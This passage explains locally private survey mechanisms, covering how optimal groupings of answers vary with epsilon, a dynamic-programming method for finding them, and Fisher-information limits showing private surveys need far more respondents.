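|---|---|---|---|
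| 1 | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 0.305 | 0.354 | 0.324 |
| 5 | 0.533 | 0.965 | 0.970 |

The highest figure in each row is the best that any locally private mechanism can achieve. More groups preserve more detail but make each report less reliable. At ε = 2, the best grouping keeps the extreme answers separate and merges the two middle ones, which reveal little about which distribution is correct.

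Ghazi and colleagues find the best way to partition the sorted list into groups by scoring each possible group, then building the best partition of the whole list from the best partitions of its prefixes. For k values, the number of steps grows as k³. A hundred values take about a million steps, whereas the linear program would need 2^100 variables.

If the reports must be single bits, the best place to divide the list can also change with ε. Saha and Ramdas (2026) show in *Optimal e-variables under constraints* that the best two-output mechanism for relative entropy always divides the values at some threshold of the likelihood ratio, but the threshold doesn't have to be 1. In the survey at ε = 2, separating "never" from the other three answers gives 0.317, slightly more than the 0.305 from dividing the list in the middle. If the record is a yes-or-no answer, ordinary randomised response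 is optimal for every ε.

Even the best local mechanism needs many respondents. Amorino and Gloter study Fisher information, which measures how precisely an analyst can estimate an unknown parameter from each record. When the parameter is the share of people who would answer yes, any locally private mechanism can provide at most about ε² per person for small ε. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.01, compared with 4 for an unrandomised answer when the share is one half. A private survey therefore needs about 400 times as many people for the same precision.
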